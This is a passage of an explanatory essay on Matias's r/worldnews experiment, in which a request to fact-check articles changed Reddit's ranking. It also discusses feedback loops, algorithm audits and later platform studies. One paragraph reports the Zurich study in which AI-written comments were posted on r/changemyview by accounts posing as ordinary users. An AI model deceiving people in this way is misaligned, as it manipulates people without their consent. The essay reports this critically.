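| Main measure of the algorithm | Vote score after 24 hours | Rank position over seven hours |
| Score with fact-checking message | About half the control score | Lower than control |
| Score with request to downvote | 1.31 times control, not significant | Lower than control |
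| Effect on number of comments | Increase, with early articles included | Shorter discussions with both messages |

Timing may explain part of the disagreement over scores. The 2023 result covers the first 200 minutes, and articles in the voting condition could have started slowly and caught up by the next day. Matias also switched from ratios to average differences in points and added about 400 articles.

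The disagreement over comments probably comes more from which articles he counted. In the interim report, he separated the vote scores by period but pooled all 840 articles when he estimated that each message had doubled the number of comments with links. If the early articles with messages were far more popular than the controls, they would have attracted long discussions, and much of the doubling could have come from those nine days.

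The articles added after 20 January may have pushed the averages the other way. The interim analysis had 20,766 comments, or about 25 per discussion. The 2023 paper has 35,090, so the later articles must have drawn at least 14,000, an average of 35 or more per discussion. Many of those comments may have come from a few very large discussions in the control condition. If the articles in those discussions also drew a lot of upvotes, they would raise the average control score and make the voting condition look worse than it had in January.

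## What does the study imply for research on AI systems that adapt to people?

Someone reading Reddit's published code could work out that a downvote lowers an article's ranking, but not whether a request to fact-check would lead readers to downvote. In the trial, scores from the first nine days suggested the opposite effect from later scores. From cases like this, Matias argues that researchers have to study people and algorithms together, in the settings where they interact, because each keeps reacting to the other.

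Matias and Wright (2022) make the argument most fully in *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops*. One of their cases is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List, software that directed police towards particular people. When officers followed the list, they met the people on it. The software counted each meeting as further police contact, which moved the person up the list. The list could therefore become more lopsided without an engineer changing anything. The city dropped it in 2020, after lawsuits and critical research.

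In another case, from 2012, Instagram restricted searches for material that promoted self-harm and eating disorders, but the people who posted it adapted to the restriction and gained popularity. Testing the new search function alone would have shown only that it blocked the listed terms, as intended.

Matias and Wright seem to overstate their case when they claim that nobody can test adaptive algorithms for bias because the algorithms work like mirrors rather than judges. Their own review describes a measured disparity in advertising systems, which learned to show fewer job and housing opportunities to women and people of colour. Their better point is that measuring a disparity doesn't identify a remedy, since the cause may be the software, people's behaviour or both.

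In a *Nature* comment titled *Humans and algorithms work together — so study them together*, Matias (2023) discussed the same problem using a case then before the US Supreme Court. ISIS had killed Nohemi Gonzalez in Paris in 2015, and her father wanted Google held responsible for YouTube's recommendations of extremist videos. Matias pointed out that such a recommendation could come from a mixture of a viewer's history, overlaps with other people's viewing and general popularity. A week after the comment appeared, the court ruled on the case without settling whether platforms are liable for what their algorithms recommend.

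### What laboratory audits and security research miss

In an algorithm audit, researchers feed a system chosen inputs and infer how it works from the outputs. They often use sock puppets, which are automated accounts that imitate users. An audit of Reddit's ranking could show how far an article falls when it loses 200 votes, but not whether a sticky comment causes that loss, because sock puppets vote as their programmers tell them to.

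Simulations have the same difficulty. Researchers can build artificial readers and run them on a copy of a news feed, but they must first decide how those readers respond to a moderator's message, which was unknown in the r/worldnews case.

Field experiments have the opposite weakness. Matias could observe the fall in rank but could not find out whether Reddit's live system counted comments, which someone with access to the code could have checked in minutes. The trial therefore supports using field experiments alongside audits rather than in place of them.

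Security researchers have long studied how outsiders influence ranking systems. Their standard case is the shilling attack, in which someone uses fake accounts to push a product up or down a list of recommendations. According to Matias, these researchers treat a successful attack as a fault to repair and learn nothing general from it about how people and algorithms behave together. Unlike fake accounts, the readers of r/worldnews were real people who each decided how to vote, and they acted on a message that everyone could see.

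Reddit may find it hard to distinguish sincere readers from hired ones, because a few hundred of either who downvote the same story within an hour produce much the same data. If Reddit's engineers had treated the trial as an attack and adjusted the ranking to resist it, they would have removed the effect that Matias was trying to understand.

### Can findings about a changing algorithm generalise?

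Matias and Wright report a more basic doubt, which they attribute to the geographer Rob Kitchin. General knowledge about how to change an algorithm's behaviour may be impossible to obtain, because engineers keep rewriting the software, the software keeps adjusting to its users, and users differ from one place to the next. On this view, a field experiment shows what happened in one place at one time, and its result may not hold elsewhere or later. The r/worldnews trial illustrates the problem, since its result reversed after Reddit changed its scoring.

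How much this doubt matters depends on which finding one wants to apply elsewhere. The figure of 25 places almost certainly won't transfer, even to the same subreddit in another year. The claim that a message that lowers net votes will tend to lower rank, where a ranking rewards net votes, is more likely to transfer. But that claim comes mostly from the ranking formula, and the hard part is still predicting which messages lower net votes. The most modest claim, that an appeal to readers can change what an algorithm promotes, needs only one sound example. Matias relies on this claim in the 2023 paper, where he argues that policymakers would benefit from knowing that such effects can occur, even if each lasts only until the next software change.

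Matias also suggests that communities repeat an experiment in other places and at other times to see how much the result varies. After adopting a policy, a community can keep withholding it from a small random share of cases. These continuing trials, which Matias calls "audit randomizations", would let moderators see when an effect had faded or reversed.

The warning could take months. At the trial's pace of about 15 articles a day, moderators who adopted the fact-checking message but left one article in ten without it would have needed nearly four months to collect 172 comparison articles, the number used for the rank results. They might detect an elevenfold change in scores sooner, but scores vary so much that a few popular stories could also cause a false alarm.

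Matias also suggests using methods that adapt as effects shift, such as contextual bandits. A contextual bandit is a program that repeatedly chooses among several actions, records the results and gradually favours the action that has worked best in similar circumstances. On r/worldnews, it might learn to post the message under crime stories but not under political ones. It would still occasionally try the less favoured action, so it could adjust if Reddit changed its ranking.

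This keeps moderators from sticking with a policy that has stopped working, but as the program favours one action, it collects less data about the others. The program is also a second algorithm that adapts to people, and it and Reddit's ranking algorithm could react to each other in ways that neither Reddit nor the moderators intended.

Companies can also use this uncertainty to claim less responsibility. Matias and Wright cite Nick Clegg, then a senior Facebook executive, who argued that the company was less responsible for the results because its predictable algorithms were responding to unpredictable people. But if nobody can predict what a system will do among its users, that is at least as good a reason to make the company test it with them as to excuse the company.

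### Could people who spread falsehoods do the same?

If a pinned message can push a tabloid story down the page, the moderators of a conspiracy forum could use one to push down an accurate report. They might not need to ask for downvotes. "Please check this story" sounds responsible under any headline, and regular readers would take it as a sign that the moderators distrust the source.

The 2017 data can't rule this out, because the trial had no comparison group of trusted outlets and so couldn't show whether the message lowers the ranking of false stories more than true ones. An experiment could test this by putting the same message above reports from a reliable news agency. If those reports fell just as far in the rankings, moderators would have a general tool for burying articles, and whether that was good would depend on who used it.

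Keeping such results secret would offer little protection against manipulation. Between 2019 and 2021, Reddit restricted and then banned several communities that had a history of manipulating its algorithms to amplify hatred, and they had done so without the help of an academic paper. Ordinary moderators had less evidence than those groups about what worked. Matias also notes that Facebook, YouTube and Twitter all developed systems that use public input to assess the quality of information, which gives more people a reason to try to influence that input.

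### Research led by the community

Matias wants the people who live with an algorithm to help decide what researchers test. Matias and Wright say that affected communities should be "equal partners" in assessing these systems, because they have the most at stake and know the setting best. Another reason is independence, since companies rarely publish evaluations of their own policies and the public distrusts research that companies pay for.

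The r/worldnews trial supports part of this. The moderators supplied the question, the list of sites and a plausible explanation of the result. A researcher without their experience might not have thought of a fact-checking campaign as a risk. But that experience was a poor guide to the answer, so the experiment was worth running. The moderators also represented only some of the people affected, and not the journalists whose articles fell in the rankings.

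An experiment on another subreddit, r/changemyview, was run very differently from Matias's. Researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there from accounts that passed for ordinary users, to test how well AI could persuade people. They told the moderators only after collecting the data. The moderators, whose rules banned undisclosed AI comments, made the experiment public in April 2025 and objected strongly.

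Matias has since extended the case for public involvement to AI more broadly. In *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, Matias and Price (2025) argue that what AI systems do, "from decision-making algorithms to generative AI", depends on several layers of social context. They also argue that people with direct experience of these systems can help researchers design evaluations, collect data and interpret the results. They do not predict how a request to fact-check would affect a chatbot, and the Reddit trial offers no evidence on that either.

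CivilServant, the software behind the trial, remained in use for years afterward. In October 2025, Citizens and Technology Lab reported that it had supported nearly continuous research for almost a decade. The lab listed eleven projects, including work on harassment and partisan conflict, on thanking and welcoming contributors to Wikipedia, and on how algorithms handled information about COVID-19. None of the titles clearly describes a repeat of the fact-checking trial, but the list doesn't name the original trial either.

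### Later experiments on other platforms

Three later studies are relevant to the 2017 result, but none replicates it. A replication would have to assign a request to readers at random and then measure what a ranking algorithm did.

In the most similar study, researchers tried to change YouTube's recommendations by playing videos from verified, politically balanced news channels in the background, so that YouTube's software would register an interest in news. They tested this on 8,600 sock puppets and in a month-long randomised experiment with 2,142 frequent users. The background videos increased both how much news YouTube recommended and how much people watched. Encouraging users to watch more news had no observable effect.

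This supports the idea that outsiders can steer an algorithm through the behaviour it observes. It also makes Matias's approach less appealing, because persuasion failed and the method that worked bypassed people's choices. The comparison isn't exact, since watching more news is a lasting change of habit for one person, while a single vote on r/worldnews takes a second and affects the page everyone sees.

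A second group of researchers worked with the search engine DuckDuckGo, which let them alter the ranking directly. Their experiment covered more than 463,000 results pages for searches about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, in ten countries and six languages. Each page contained at least one link to a Russian state-affiliated outlet that the researchers classed as a source of misinformation. On some pages they moved those links down by a varying number of places, around eight in the stronger version and around six in the weaker one. On others they added an information panel or a row of related news stories.

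Users chose a misinformation link on 5.84% of the unaltered pages and on 2.90% of the pages with the stronger demotion. The weaker demotion cut the rate by nearly 30%. The information panels did not change the rate by a statistically significant amount. Related news stories increased clicks on news by 40% but did not significantly reduce clicks on misinformation.

The result fills a gap in the r/worldnews evidence, where nobody measured how many people opened an article. It is now more plausible that a fall in rank would keep some readers from opening a misleading story, at least near the top of a list. The result is much weaker evidence about the message that caused the fall. DuckDuckGo's panels gave people facts without asking them to do anything, and the researchers moved the links themselves, so readers' behavior could not affect the ranking.

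The audit of r/popular by Chan and colleagues, mentioned earlier for its findings on recent comments, comes nearest to the moderators' original fear. r/popular collects busy posts from across Reddit. The researchers recorded its top 100 every two minutes for about 11 months and analysed a random sample of 10,000 posts. One of their models estimates the odds that a post in the top 50 will still be there two minutes later:

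| If this doubles, other things equal | Change in the odds of staying |
|---|---|
| Votes in the last ten minutes | +161% |
| Total comments | +92% |
| Comments in the last ten minutes | +19% |
| Share of comments that were toxic or removed | +3% |
| Age of the post | −39% |
| Vote score | −48% |

On this feed, posts with long discussions tended to stay longer, as the moderators of r/worldnews had expected on theirs. The last row is a reason for caution, because higher scores surely don't make Reddit drop a post. Among posts with equal recent votes, one with a higher total has probably already collected most of its votes and passed its peak. The model can't fully separate what the algorithm rewards from what tends to happen to fading posts, and the figure for comments could mislead in a similar way. Matias's random assignment avoids that problem, which is the main reason to prefer a smaller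 experiment to a much larger set of observations.

### Reddit's feeds and data access in late 2026

A repeat of the trial today would run on a different Reddit. The company has dropped r/all, one of its two main site-wide lists of popular posts, and now points people to r/popular, according to Nerdist's *REDDIT Officially Drops r/all from the Platform*. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the company would also stop showing r/popular to new users because "we've outgrown a singular front page for everyone", as quoted in Stocktwits' *Reddit’s CEO Wants To Build ‘The Most Human Place On The Internet’*.

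Personal feeds are taking its place. Oberoi (2026), in *Reddit is taking a page out of TikTok's book*, reported on 28 October that Reddit was splitting the home feed in two and would release the change worldwide over the following weeks. "For You" mixes posts from communities a person has joined with recommendations from elsewhere. "Following" leaves out the recommendations. Reddit had been testing the split on a small share of users since 2 September, and Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026) reproduce Reddit's notice that the app would reopen in whichever feed a person had used last.

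These changes concern the home feed rather than the list inside r/worldnews that Matias measured. But the more people find their news through For You, the less that list determines what they see. A fall of 25 places is clear only when everyone sees the same ranking. In a personal feed, the same message could push an article down for one reader and up for another who tends to click on arguments. To measure that, researchers would need either many volunteers willing to share what appears on their screens or sock puppet accounts, which have their own limits.

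Collecting the data is also becoming harder. CivilServant depends on Reddit's API, which lets outside programs use the site. Rijo (2026) reports in *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* that Reddit stopped taking new requests for public access on 31 October 2026, will begin removing unregistered apps on 12 January 2027, and will end public access for everyone else in March. As recently as August, the company had said it would continue to support limited public access.

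Academic researchers and others will have to move their tools to Reddit's developer platform or obtain a written agreement. Either route might allow another trial like the one on r/worldnews, but Reddit would then set the conditions of access for research on its own algorithm.
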